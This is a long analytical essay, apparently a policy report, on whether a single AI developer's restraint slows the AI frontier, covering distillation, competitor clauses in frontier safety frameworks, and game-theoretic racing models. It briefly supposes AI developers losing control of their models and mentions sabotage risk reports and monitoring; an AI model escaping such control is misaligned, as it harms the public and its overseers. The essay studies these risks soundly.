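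Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing access would be a temporary setback and would hurt independent companies most, because they lack the data that a phone maker or video platform collects. Epoch AI's estimate allows a rough calculation of how long the setback might last. Suppose distillation reduces a follower's compute needs threefold. If the follower's compute grows fivefold a year and its methods become three times as efficient, its effective compute grows 15-fold a year. It would need ln 3 / ln 15 years, or about five months, to make up for the loss. A follower that was four months behind would fall to nine months behind and stay there. If the leader stopped entirely, it would delay the frontier by nine months instead of four.

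That calculation assumes that every possible teacher disappears, but a single leader can withhold only its own models. In November, a follower that lost access to Claude Fable 5.2 could still have learned from GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored three index points lower. A stronger teacher also does not always produce a better student. *SOD* (2026) found that a very small student trained with a standard method did worse with a 14-billion-parameter teacher than with a 4-billion-parameter one. Lambert reports that open developers have struggled to use the strongest models as teachers.

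The public could not use Claude Mythos Preview or its successor, Mythos 5, and Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil either model. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 still reached roughly comparable hacking ability about five months after Mythos Preview appeared. However, Z.ai had been copying such skills from another American company's best model before GLM-5.3 came out, so the case doesn't show what would happen if followers had no strong model to distil.

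A better test would be a capability that all the leading developers kept to themselves for a year or more. Followers should fall some months behind and then keep pace if distillation only saves them compute, but the gap should keep widening if they need a supply of new outputs from the leaders' models. Researchers would have to allow for changes in chip supply and for what followers learn from published papers and the leaders' former employees.

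They would also need to know which developers had really trained their models without a teacher. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) describes a statistical test for traces of a particular teacher in a model's outputs. On seven public models distilled from R1, the test was correct in 26 of 28 trials and never identified the wrong teacher. Its accuracy was only about 60 percent on teachers for which the researchers had not calibrated it. Even a perfect test would show only that a model had learned from a given teacher. To measure how much the teacher's text helped, a developer would have to train the same large model with and without it and publish both results.

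## Do rivals' releases loosen the limits that cautious developers set themselves?

In the calculations so far, a cautious developer's limits stayed fixed while its rivals caught up. But developers write these limits themselves, and several have reserved the right to relax them if a rival is less careful. A permissive developer could then raise the frontier by leading others to relax their limits, even if it never has the strongest model.

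In the earlier example, the cautious developer can reach a capability level of 100 but is willing to go only to 70. Suppose the permissive developer has reached 75. The cautious developer's customers can now get a better model elsewhere, and some of its researchers would rather work on a more capable model. Its managers reason that a level-75 model is available anyway, so a similar model of their own would add little danger. They raise their limit to 80 to get back in front. The frontier is now at 80, a level the permissive developer could not have reached by itself.

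### Total risk and added risk

A developer can judge a new model by the chance that it contributes to a catastrophe, or by how much it raises the chance of a catastrophe given what other companies already offer. Policy documents often call these absolute and marginal risk.

Judging a model by the risk it adds is sometimes sensible. If an equally capable model without safeguards is already on the market, anyone who wants help with a weapon will use that one, so a careful company protects hardly anybody by withholding its own.

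The trouble comes when developers apply the test again and again. Suppose two developers take turns releasing models, and each accepts any release that adds no more than half a percentage point to the yearly chance of a catastrophe. If R₀ is the chance at the start and d is the largest step they accept, the chance after n releases can be as high as

R = R₀ + n × d.

The total starts at zero and reaches 2 percent after four releases and 5 percent after ten, though no release adds more than half a point. Developers who had agreed on a total limit of 2 percent would stop after the fourth release.

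If developers only matched the best model available, d would be zero, and everyone would move up to the highest level and stay there. The level keeps rising only if developers also tolerate small steps beyond it. Competition gives them a reason to, because a model that only equals a rival's wins few customers.

Judging each model only by the risk it adds also assigns responsibility poorly. If five companies sell equally dangerous models, withdrawing any one of them would not reduce the risk, so each company can truthfully report that it adds none, even though the five together create all of it.

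The argument mostly fails for accidents. Suppose each of five companies independently has a 1 percent chance of losing control of its own model. The chance that at least one does is 4.9 percent, and the fifth company adds almost one percentage point of that, even though the other four already pose a risk. A rival's release can make a company's model less useful to criminals, but it doesn't make the company less likely to lose control of that model. The usual calculation also leaves out how a release affects later ones, by giving rivals something to learn from, distil or beat.

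### Competitor clauses at other companies

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's policy for capabilities that could lead to severe harm. When OpenAI announced the current version in April 2025, it wrote that if another frontier developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". It would do so only if it first rigorously confirmed that the risk landscape had changed, publicly acknowledged the adjustment, judged that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and kept its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that the provision drew criticism.

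The condition about overall risk tests the risk added by each adjustment, so a series of adjustments could each pass it and still amount to a large change. The last condition sets a minimum, but that minimum falls whenever the least careful rival weakens its safeguards. Public acknowledgement may be the most useful of the four conditions, because outsiders can see whether OpenAI has done it.

OpenAI may soon replace this text. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a new version was on the way. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the 2025 announcement. It also classed Astra as the first model to reach the framework's "Critical" level for hacking and required stronger safeguards for it. According to Constantin, the new monitoring uses about 20 percent more compute.

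OpenAI tightened its safeguards, although it could have argued that Anthropic already had a model with exceptional hacking skills and that Astra added little. The most likely reason is its own experience with the Hugging Face incident, which OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites alongside the early test results for Astra. So a company with a competitor clause does not always use it, at least just after an accident.

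The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework contained a broader reservation. The company wrote that its protocols would protect society only if all relevant developers provided similar protection, and that its own adoption of them might depend on what others did. It did not specify which actions by a rival would affect that decision.

Under Meta's 2025 framework, a model reached the highest risk level only if it would "uniquely enable" one of the catastrophes Meta had described. Once a rival's model could do the same, Meta's model no longer met that condition, so Meta had little need for a separate clause loosening its limits in response to competitors.

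Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which explains how companies can comply with parts of the AI Act, companies assess a model's total risk. A company that signs the code's safety chapter may proceed with a model only if it finds the model's systemic risks acceptable. But the company makes that judgment itself, and the level of risk it accepts could still rise as rivals release more.

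### What Anthropic promised before 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) made a much stricter promise "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. It listed capability thresholds and the safeguards each one required. One threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons.

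If a model crossed a threshold before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would first try temporary measures, such as blocking some answers. If those were not enough, it would withdraw the model or delete its weights. It would also pause training of any equally capable model until its security was good enough. A model that could dramatically speed up AI progress would require at least enough security to stop thieves working for a state.

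Anthropic qualified all of this in a footnote. If another developer passed or was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because it would add little to the risk. It would then acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to act.

This exception had widened over time. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, traces it to the original 2023 policy. That version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. From 2024, Anthropic could loosen them if an ordinary competitor had weaker safeguards.

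### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, drops the promise to pause and splits the remaining promises into two groups. Anthropic still commits on its own to the protections it already had, including filters that block help with biological and chemical weapons. Its stricter standards, including security against state-backed thieves, are now recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic will promote but does not promise to meet alone.

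In its place, Anthropic publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals and, every three to six months, a Risk Report on its models. The goals are public but not binding, though they have led to some work. One goal was for Anthropic to find weaknesses in its own weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company met this goal in October, almost three months early. However, Anthropic judged the result itself, and a company could meet goals like this one while building the most capable model it can.

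Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic's default used to be a high standard, which it could lower if competitors fell short, but is now a lower standard, which it will raise if competitors raise theirs or if Anthropic is clearly ahead.

The remaining promises to delay are in an appendix, which Anthropic kept in version 3.4, effective July 8, 2026. They apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning roughly those that could replace the company's entire research staff or set off a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. Anthropic will delay such a model in two situations:

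- It has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". It will then wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind. It will then wait until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

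The case that matters most here lies in between, when rivals are close behind and at least one of them is careless. Anthropic has not promised to delay then, so a single permissive developer near the front is enough to mean that neither promise applies. This case also looks the most likely, because leads at the frontier have been narrow and brief.

The July revision also narrowed the definition of a highly capable model. In version 3.1, Anthropic counted a doubling in the speed of AI progress over what it would expect without AI's help. Under version 3.4, steady or slowing progress does not count, even if it would have been far slower without AI tools. The promise about a lead may therefore take effect later than it would have in April.

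If Anthropic considers the risk from the industry's models high and goes ahead partly because its own share of that risk is small, it must compare its capabilities and safeguards with those of its competitors in its Risk Report. It must also describe in the report what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison with rivals plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees the company's mission, must both approve.

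| Policy | When the company may use weaker standards | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 1.0 (2023) | A reckless actor is about to cause a global catastrophe | Extreme emergencies only |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (2025) | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk and press for regulation |
| OpenAI, version 2 (2025) | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Confirm the change, announce the adjustment, add no meaningful risk, stay more protective |
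| Anthropic, version 3.4 (2026) | By default, unless it has a clear lead or all relevant rivals have strong safeguards | Explain the decision, with approval from the board and trust if rivals' risks play a major role |

The policy still allows Anthropic to stop. In its notes on version 3.1, Anthropic (2026) stressed that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company paused the general release of new advanced models in November. But Anthropic gave up the obligation to stop, which had let outsiders say in advance when it ought to do so.

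### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main reason, which it wrote into the policy itself, was that a company pausing alone would let developers with weaker protections set the pace. Its second reason was that the old policy distorted its judgement. Declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold could force the company to stop, so its staff had a strong incentive to conclude that no model had.

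Events just before the change make this believable. On February 10, two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher. It admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Version 3.0 then removed that threshold and kept only a higher one. This could be an honest company dropping a rule that was distorting its tests, or a company removing a rule shortly before it would have applied. Anthropic did publish a sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6, although by its own finding the rule did not yet require one.

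Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, also argued that some of the old standards were out of reach. According to Williams and Freund's summary of his post, the protections already in place had taken great effort, the highest level of security was not currently possible, and sufficient regulation did not look likely. A company that cannot meet a standard it has promised to meet can stop work, break the promise or redefine it.

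A pause might still be worthwhile as a warning to everyone else, but only if they believed it. A company can become unable to show that a model is safe long before it can prove that the model is dangerous. Anthropic strengthened its protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk of weapons misuse was low. Nine months later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. If it had stopped work in that period, competitors could have dismissed the warning and taken its customers.

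Williams and Freund at first disliked the new policy but came to view it more favourably. They think dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, since doing so will no longer cause the same scandal. But they had doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. They also argue that if Anthropic sees the problem as one of collective action, then by its own reasoning it should push harder for regulation than it has.

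### Does the prediction come true because companies act on it?

Critics of version 3.0 replied that a careful company becomes less careful itself if it keeps up with careless rivals under similar standards, and that the next company can then cite it as a reason to do the same. They saw the policy as contributing to the lack of caution it describes in the industry.

The reversed default makes this worry more serious. Suppose three developers each promise to match the weakest safeguards among the other two. Safeguards will stay strong if all three start with strong ones and weak if all three start with weak ones, because in both cases each developer is already keeping its promise. A policy that starts with strong safeguards and allows exceptions can therefore have quite a different result from one that starts with weak safeguards and allows improvements, even when both depend equally on what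 rivals do.

But the strong outcome in this example is fragile, because a single developer that ignores what the others do can lead them all to loosen their limits. SpaceXAI may be such a developer. If its management would have gone ahead whatever Anthropic promised, the old footnote might have released Anthropic from its promise anyway. So the critics' argument is strongest for companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose detailed policies could plausibly change in response to Anthropic's.

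Williams and Freund share part of the worry, because many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's and some might now weaken their promises without adding anything like the Risk Reports. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or voided their pledges to pause, but this is poor evidence that Anthropic's change in February caused theirs. Anthropic had broadened its competitor clause in October 2024, Google DeepMind published its reservation in February 2025, and OpenAI followed in April. The companies may have copied one another, or they may all have reacted to the same competition and lack of regulation.

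### The race to the top

Amodei accepts that commercial competition can lower safety standards, but argues that there is also strong pressure to raise them. In a "Race to the Top", one company shows that a responsible practice is workable, and rivals adopt it to avoid losing out. Amodei adds that the term does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

Amodei's main example is recruitment. Many people have joined Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices. Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and reports that after a few such conversations those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

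The mechanism is plausible because top researchers are scarce and companies compete hard for them, but the account is thin evidence for it. It comes from the chief executive of the company it flatters, leaves the practices unidentified, and gives no count of the rivals that adopted them or of those that only expressed interest. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, makes a related complaint that the essay's opening offers more assertion than argument for the claim that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

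The spread of safety frameworks is better evidence. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and by early 2026 eleven other companies had adopted similar ones, according to Williams and Freund. The frameworks also became a basis for legislation in California, New York and the European Union. Many developers had promised governments at a 2024 summit in Seoul that they would publish such policies, so Anthropic's example was not the only cause. But they had Anthropic's framework to work from, and theirs share its basic design of thresholds tied to safeguards.

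Rivals mostly copied the form of the leader's framework. The Future of Life Institute gave some of the resulting frameworks failing grades, so publishing one evidently requires little. More companies also adopted exceptions that let them relax their limits in response to competitors' behaviour. If companies imitate the leader's policy, they can do so as easily when it becomes weaker as when it becomes stricter.

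A newer case that may prove more informative began in the autumn of 2026, when Anthropic committed on its own to work with outside evaluators who have employee-like access. It has since begun doing so. According to Amodei, a White House accord then advocated similar steps across the industry. If OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta grant outsiders comparable access before any law requires it, they will have copied a measure that requires a company to give up some privacy and control.

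Cost probably determines how far this upward pull extends. Anthropic's policy includes a small version of the race to the top. Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match any competitor's safeguard that is clearly better, but only if it can do so at comparable or lower cost, and it does not promise to delay a model for this. A filter against weapons questions or a published risk report can spread on such terms, and can make a given level of capability safer. Holding back a more capable model loses revenue, especially when rivals do not follow, so the race to the top is weakest on the one practice that would lower the frontier.

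## What do formal models predict when one developer slows down alone?

A developer that slows down alone gives up revenue, and the benefit depends on how its rivals react. Real slowdowns are few and recent, so economists have used mathematical models to predict that reaction. The predicted effects range from none to a delay much longer than the developer's lead. The models differ mainly in their assumptions about where the danger comes from and whether followers need the leader to progress.

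### When the most reckless developer decides

The strong form of the claim is close to a theorem in the model of Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*. Each of N players chooses how loosely to restrict its version of a new technology. Looser restrictions, written as a higher x, make the technology stronger and more dangerous. If any player passes some unknown threshold, catastrophe strikes everyone, so its probability F(x_max) depends only on the boldest choice. Otherwise the players compete for a prize, and player i wins with probability

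x_i^s / (x_1^s + … + x_N^s),

where s measures how much a small advantage counts.

A player below the highest level chosen can loosen its restrictions a little and improve its odds of winning without adding any risk. In equilibrium, therefore, all players choose the same level. Whether a given level can last depends only on the player that values winning most, since that player would be the first to gain from exceeding it. A cautious player that holds back alone does not reduce the risk and probably loses the prize.

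The common level can be dangerous even if nobody cares much about winning. Suppose that two players each value victory at a tenth of what they would lose in a catastrophe, and that risk rises in proportion to x. In the safest equilibrium, the chance of catastrophe is 7 percent when s = 3 and 42 percent when s = 30, where a small lead nearly guarantees victory.

More players make this contest safer, as long as the prize is worth no more than the loss from a catastrophe. With ten players and s = 3, the risk falls to under 3 percent, because a small step forward is less likely to beat nine rivals than one. Under the unilateralist's curse, more players raise the risk, but that effect comes from errors of judgement, and Polborn's players all know the odds. In a later model, from *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), more competitors also raise the risk.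 Firms in that model divide a fixed pool of resources between speed and safety, and splitting the pool among more firms shifts it towards speed.

In Polborn's model, players move once, at the same time, and can reach any level of technology for free, so no player has a lead to give up or can react to what another does. Polborn notes that if stronger technology cost money, players who cared much less about winning might stay at a lower level than the rest.

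### Racing and pacing behind a safety threshold

The two firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, whose speeds range from zero to one, can react to each other at any date. Write A for the frontier, the higher of their two capabilities. A safety threshold X, the highest capability that existing safety methods can handle, rises at a fixed speed g between zero and one. The danger depends on the distance

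D = A − X.

At or below the threshold there is no risk. Above it, disaster arrives at a rate λ(D) that can rise with the distance, and it ends both firms' profits for good. The follower's capability adds no danger, so on this point the model agrees with Polborn's. Until disaster strikes, firm i earns profits at the rate

exp(αA_i − βA_j), with α > β > 0.

Its profits grow with its own capability and shrink with its rival's, but rise overall if both advance together.

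The results are easiest to follow if λ is constant above the threshold. Suppose both firms are exactly at the threshold and discount future profits at rate r. If they race forever, each can expect profits worth 1/(r − (α − β) + λ) times their current rate. If they pace, advancing only as fast as safety does, the figure is 1/(r − g(α − β)). Racing is worth more when

λ < (1 − g)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the profit growth that both firms give up by pacing together. When the hazard is below this amount, either firm would gain by abandoning a joint slowdown, so no such slowdown can last.

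A firm that slows while its rival races loses more growth, because the rival's progress keeps reducing the firm's profits. It loses (1 − g)α, so it will slow alone only if λ exceeds this amount. Between the two cutoffs, a firm does best to race if its rival does, but pacing can be its best reply if the rival paces too.

In an invented example, racing raises a firm's profits at a continuous rate of 60 percent a year, the rival's racing lowers them at 30 percent a year, and safety advances at half speed. The cutoffs are then hazards of 0.15 and 0.30 a year.

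| Yearly chance of disaster above the threshold | What can last |
|---|---|
| Under 14 percent | Only racing |
| 14 to 26 percent | Racing or pacing |
| Over 26 percent | Pacing, but not endless racing by both firms |

These chances are high because the firms count only their own lost profits. Firms that also counted other people's losses would slow down at lower risks. Faster safety progress and more patient firms also favour pacing, but firms may still race even when safety progress is very fast.

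### What happens to a leader that slows down

In the middle range, the same slowdown can succeed or fail depending on what the firms expect of each other. In the paper's example, the leader is slightly ahead and exactly at the safety threshold. It slows to the speed of safety, and the follower races until it catches up. If the follower then slows too, neither firm is ever in danger again. If the follower keeps racing, the leader gets a short safe period but loses its lead. It earns 0.3396 in total for each unit of its initial profit rate, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start. That 1.5 percent difference is enough to make a profit-maximising leader race.

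A leader that is already above the threshold may pause completely until safety or its rival catches up. If the rival catches up first, both wait for safety to catch up. The leader may also race a little further before pausing, which raises its profits and delays the loss of its lead. But if safety is too far behind, the leader would lose so much by waiting that it never pauses, so cooperation has to begin before capabilities get too far ahead of safety.

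In all these cases the follower races for as long as it is behind, so a leader that slows down must expect to lose its lead even when its restraint works. It can hope that the follower will stop when it catches up instead of going past.

Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. The paper also considers firms whose models become visible, earn profits and create risk only after a delay L. A firm that secretly races during this time builds a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival can react. The rival can then race too but can't undo the lead. In the middle range, pacing therefore lasts only if the delay is short enough. In the invented example, with a discount rate of 40 percent a year, firms can sustain pacing with a delay of up to about 18 months if the hazard is 0.20 a year, but only about 3 months if it is 0.16. An outside evaluator with access to unreleased models would shorten the delay.

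In an earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) studied firms that can never restart once they stop. In their model only development is dangerous, so a frontier that stands still is safe. Eventually, the proportional increase in a firm's profits from another step forward is smaller than the hazard that step adds, even if its rival stands still. If each firm can immediately see when the other stops, a firm that stops at this point knows that its rival will prefer to stop too, so one firm's decision can end the race.

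That result depends on how fast news of a stop travels and how much the firms trust each other. If news travels slowly enough, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, and disaster is then certain. Even when news travels faster, each firm would prefer to stop second. Fudenberg and Koh also let each firm suspect that its rival is a type that never stops. When trust is low enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster, even if both firms are willing to stop. Believing that a rival is probably permissive is therefore enough to produce this outcome, even if no permissive developer exists.

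Both papers model two equally able firms that know exactly how dangerous the technology is. If the firms disagreed about the danger, the one with the lower estimate might be in the range where only racing makes sense while the other was ready to pace. The follower also moves just as fast without a leader as with one, so if the leader stops and the follower keeps racing, the frontier is delayed only by the length of the lead. In the middle range, the theory does not predict which equilibrium the firms will reach.

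### The racing hurdle

In Polborn's model and in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, only the most advanced system is dangerous. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, assumes instead that every developer's programme carries its own risk of a catastrophe that ruins them all. In Gan's model, three developers go through a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses a fixed share of its compute for capability research, with 5 percent going to safety research and the rest to customers.

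Slower research gives safety knowledge more time to build up, but it also means more months spent with dangerous systems. Gan calls the net benefit of arriving a month later the value of a month, V. It is the fall in cumulative hazard H, where the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). Among N developers racing one another, each accepts another month's delay only if

V ≥ r + (N − 1)r + κ(N − 1)π.

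Gan calls the right-hand side the racing hurdle. Here r is the monthly discount rate, π is the share of the industry's total value that goes to the winner as a prize, and κ measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning. In the baseline, r is 0.25 percent and π is one half. The baseline κ is 0.075, which means a year's head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by 2.5.

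The first term reflects ordinary impatience, since a month's delay postpones the payoff and reduces its value by 0.25 percent. The delay also lowers the developer's chance of winning the prize, which reduces the value by another 2.5 percent, for a total of 2.75 percent. But only a third of the industry's hazard comes from this developer's own programme, so V has to be three times this total, about 8.3 percent, before the delay is worthwhile. The first term contributes 0.25 points of this, the second 0.5 and the third 7.5. The second term arises because the developer ignores the protection that its delay gives the other two developers.

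Under a common rule, all three developers slow down together, so none loses ground and the last two terms disappear. A month's delay is then worthwhile whenever V is above 0.25 percent. In the baseline, racing developers spend 50 percent of their compute on research, finish the takeoff period in 18 months and face a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. The best common rule for the developers cuts the research share to 0.06 percent, lengthens the takeoff period to 69 months and lowers the risk to 6 percent.

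### One developer in three holds back

Gan then fixed one developer's research share at a lower level and let the other two choose theirs freely.

| Restrained developer's research share | The other two developers' share | Risk with one restrained | Risk if all three follow the same limit | Part of the common rule's benefit achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no restraint) | 50% | 75% | 75% | – |
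| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |

When one developer almost stops its research, the other two slow down somewhat, and the risk falls by 18 percentage points. Most of that drop comes directly from the near halt of one of three dangerous programmes. If the other two developers had stayed at 50 percent, the risk would still have fallen to about 61 percent. Their slowdown accounts for the remaining four points or so.

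The effect on the frontier is much smaller. Under the model's equations, developers that cut their research share from 50 to 35 percent finish the takeoff period in about 20 months instead of 18. If only the most advanced programme were dangerous, as in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the same reaction would lower the risk only from 75 percent to about 71 percent. In this model, restraint by one developer can therefore make the world noticeably safer while barely slowing the frontier.

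The other two developers slow down because each now has a nearly even chance of winning the prize. Each therefore has more to lose in a catastrophe, and another month's lead adds proportionally less to what it expects to win.

The other developers can also speed up. A head start changes the odds most when the contest is close to even, and when the prize is small, this effect outweighs the fear of losing everything. When one of N developers slows down slightly, the others speed up if the prize is worth less than N(N − 2) times what each developer keeps whether or not it wins. That is three times for three developers and eight times for four. Gan's baseline has three developers and a prize worth exactly three times what each keeps, so a very small slowdown gets no reaction. If one of the three dropped out entirely, the same payoff formula implies that the other two would speed up only if the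 prize were worth less than what each keeps anyway.

Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, and chose κ so that racing developers would spend 50 percent of their compute on research, so none of these figures is a forecast. These choices largely explain why the contest accounts for most of the hurdle. When Gan started from a 25 percent risk instead, the racing hurdle fell from 8.3 to 1.7 percent, although a common rule still reduced the risk to about 4 percent. If the starting risk is below about 12 percent, no value of κ makes racing developers spend 50 percent of their compute on research.

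The main version of the model also assumes that developers learn nothing from one another. Gan considered the opposite extreme, in which everyone publishes capability research immediately. Nobody can then get ahead, so the contest disappears and all the developers slow to the pace of the common rule. Real companies are somewhere in between. When a leader slows down, a follower that learns from it has less to learn, which also affects how the follower responds.

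### A follower that learns from the leader

The follower in Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, is a rival country, but the same equation could describe a company. Write F for the leader's capability and F_B for the follower's. The follower's speed is

dF_B/dt = own research + δ(F − F_B).

The second term is diffusion, in which the follower closes a fixed fraction δ of the gap each month by picking up what the leader has already worked out. The follower's own research speeds up as it gets more compute and better models. If the follower overtakes the leader, diffusion stops.

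Diffusion is fast when the gap is wide and fades as the gap closes, so a leader that halts stays ahead for longer than its lead suggests. With a constant speed a for the follower's own research and a gap G when the leader halts, the time to catch up is

T = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ.

Suppose a follower six months behind the leader has been keeping pace, with 80 percent of its progress coming from diffusion. In the first six months after the leader halts, the follower closes more than two thirds of the gap. The rest takes another six months, because there is little left to copy and the follower depends on its own slow research.

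Gan's calculation assumes a 12-month catch-up time, a figure from the AI Futures Project, which is also the source of the estimate in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that a rival would need about a year. Gan worked backwards from that figure and a six-month lead to find how much diffusion would explain both, and got δ = 10.6 percent a month, with diffusion supplying 81 percent of the follower's initial progress. In the simpler constant-speed version, that share would be 94 percent for a four-month lead and 58 percent for an eight-month lead. Nobody has measured the share directly.

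If there is no diffusion, meaning the follower learns nothing from the leader, a follower with as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, and one with half as much needs exactly six months. The follower with equal compute makes the same progress faster than the leader did because chips have accumulated since then.

The effect on the frontier is larger than these catch-up times suggest. Suppose the leader stops permanently at the start of the takeoff period, which it would otherwise have finished in 18 months. The last column shows the resulting delays, calculated by solving Gan's equations for the follower.

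| Follower, six months behind | Time to catch up | Delay in finishing the takeoff period |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, with 81 percent of initial progress from diffusion | 12 months | About 30 months |
| No diffusion, half the leader's compute | 6 months | 6 months |
| No diffusion, equal compute | 4.4 months | Under 2 months |

In the baseline, the follower's own research runs at about an eighth of the leader's speed at the same capability and date. The follower catches up with the halted leader after a year and then has nobody to learn from. A six-month lead therefore lets the leader delay the frontier by two and a half years. When the follower has equal compute and doesn't need to learn from the leader, the same lead allows a delay of less than two months.

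### When slowing down raises the risk

A leader that slows without stopping can stay ahead as long as it moves at least as fast as the follower's own research. In the baseline, it needs to devote only about 0.86 percent of its compute to capability research to do this. But staying ahead does not necessarily make the world safer, because Gan assumes that the follower's programme carries its own risk of catastrophe and has weaker safety research.

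The modeled risk is 80 percent if both countries race. It falls to 29 percent if the leader pauses for 12 months at the start of the takeoff period and moves its research compute to safety work. If the leader instead adopts a ceiling on its monthly risk, the total rises from 80 to 97 percent. If it lets its researchers use only older models, the total rises to 87 percent. Either rule would have made the leader safer if it had no rival.

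The difference is timing. An early pause builds safety knowledge while models are still relatively weak. The ceiling and the older-models rule slow the leader mostly near the end, when each month is most dangerous. This gives the follower time to catch up, leaving two highly capable programmes running at once, one with poor safeguards.

The benefit of the pause also depends on whether the first country to complete the takeoff period ends the danger from both countries' programmes. Gan's baseline assumes that it does, perhaps by using its AI for defence. If each programme instead remains dangerous until it finishes, the leader's pause lowers the risk only from 99 percent in a race to 94 percent.

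### The agreement clock

A leader that pauses because it expects its rival to do the same needs enough time to notice a secret advance and restart before the rival overtakes it. Gan shows that this window shrinks during a pause, even if both sides comply and the gap in capability stays the same. Chips continue to accumulate, so a secret programme that starts later runs faster. In the baseline, where compute doubles every six months, the rival would need 12 months to catch up if it cheated at the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it cheated after a year and 5.7 months if it cheated after two.

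Gan calls this shrinking time the agreement clock and adds a simple game to work out when it runs out. Monitoring turns up a secret advance at an average rate of m findings a month. To deter cheating,

m ≥ ξ/w,

where w is the time available to respond and ξ measures how tempting it is to cheat. With Gan's illustrative payoffs, ξ is 0.383. At the start of the pause, when w is 12 months, monitoring needs a rate of 0.032 findings a month. This would catch a cheater in time only about a third of the time, but the prospect of a renewed race is enough to make cheating unattractive.

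Each country's gain from the pause is limited, so in this example neither will pay for monitoring that produces more than 0.056 findings a month. That rate deters cheating only if the response time is at least 6.9 months. The agreement can therefore hold until about month 19, or month 11 if compute doubles every three months. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement can hold until almost month 32.

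Countries that are more alike have less time. From the first day, a follower with equal compute and no diffusion can catch up in 4.4 months, so the two cannot agree at the baseline cost of monitoring. At half that cost, the minimum response time falls to about 3.4 months, and they can begin an agreement. The dates depend entirely on invented payoffs, but the direction is more reliable because it follows from compute growing while both sides' capabilities stay frozen.

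### The assumptions that decide the answer

One developer's restraint is useless if its rivals are already level with it, need nothing from it and will not respond to what it does. Polborn assumes that all players are in this position. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a leader that slows down while its rival always races gains only a delay equal to its lead. American companies that worked in parallel and released equally strong models within two weeks of each other seem fairly close to the situation Polborn assumes, though they may still share ideas over longer periods.

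Restraint by one developer is partly effective if each developer's own programme is dangerous, as with the three developers in Gan's contest, because stopping one programme removes its share of the risk whatever the others do. Restraint can also delay the frontier considerably if followers depend on diffusion from leaders. This could apply to Chinese companies with few chips, but only if every leader they can learn from slows down. Gan's equation has a single leader, so it doesn't cover a follower that switches to learning from another American company. Restraint has the largest effect when a rival is already willing to stop and is waiting for another developer to stop first, but the rival must be able to observe the stop quickly and believe it.

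Slowing down alone is self-defeating if rivals speed up because the race has become closer, or if the leader slows down so late that a less careful rival catches up at a high level of capability. It can also fail in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where a leader that has let the frontier get too far above the safety threshold no longer finds a pause worthwhile. In both models, a developer that plans to slow down alone does better to start early, although that is when the danger is hardest to demonstrate to its rivals.

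## What happened when developers held models back?

Since 2019, developers have held models back often enough to give some evidence of how rivals behave in practice. In the earlier cases, a company withheld a finished model from the public but continued its research. In the summer of 2026, leading companies announced for the first time that they had stopped some of their training.

### GPT-2 and the first Claude

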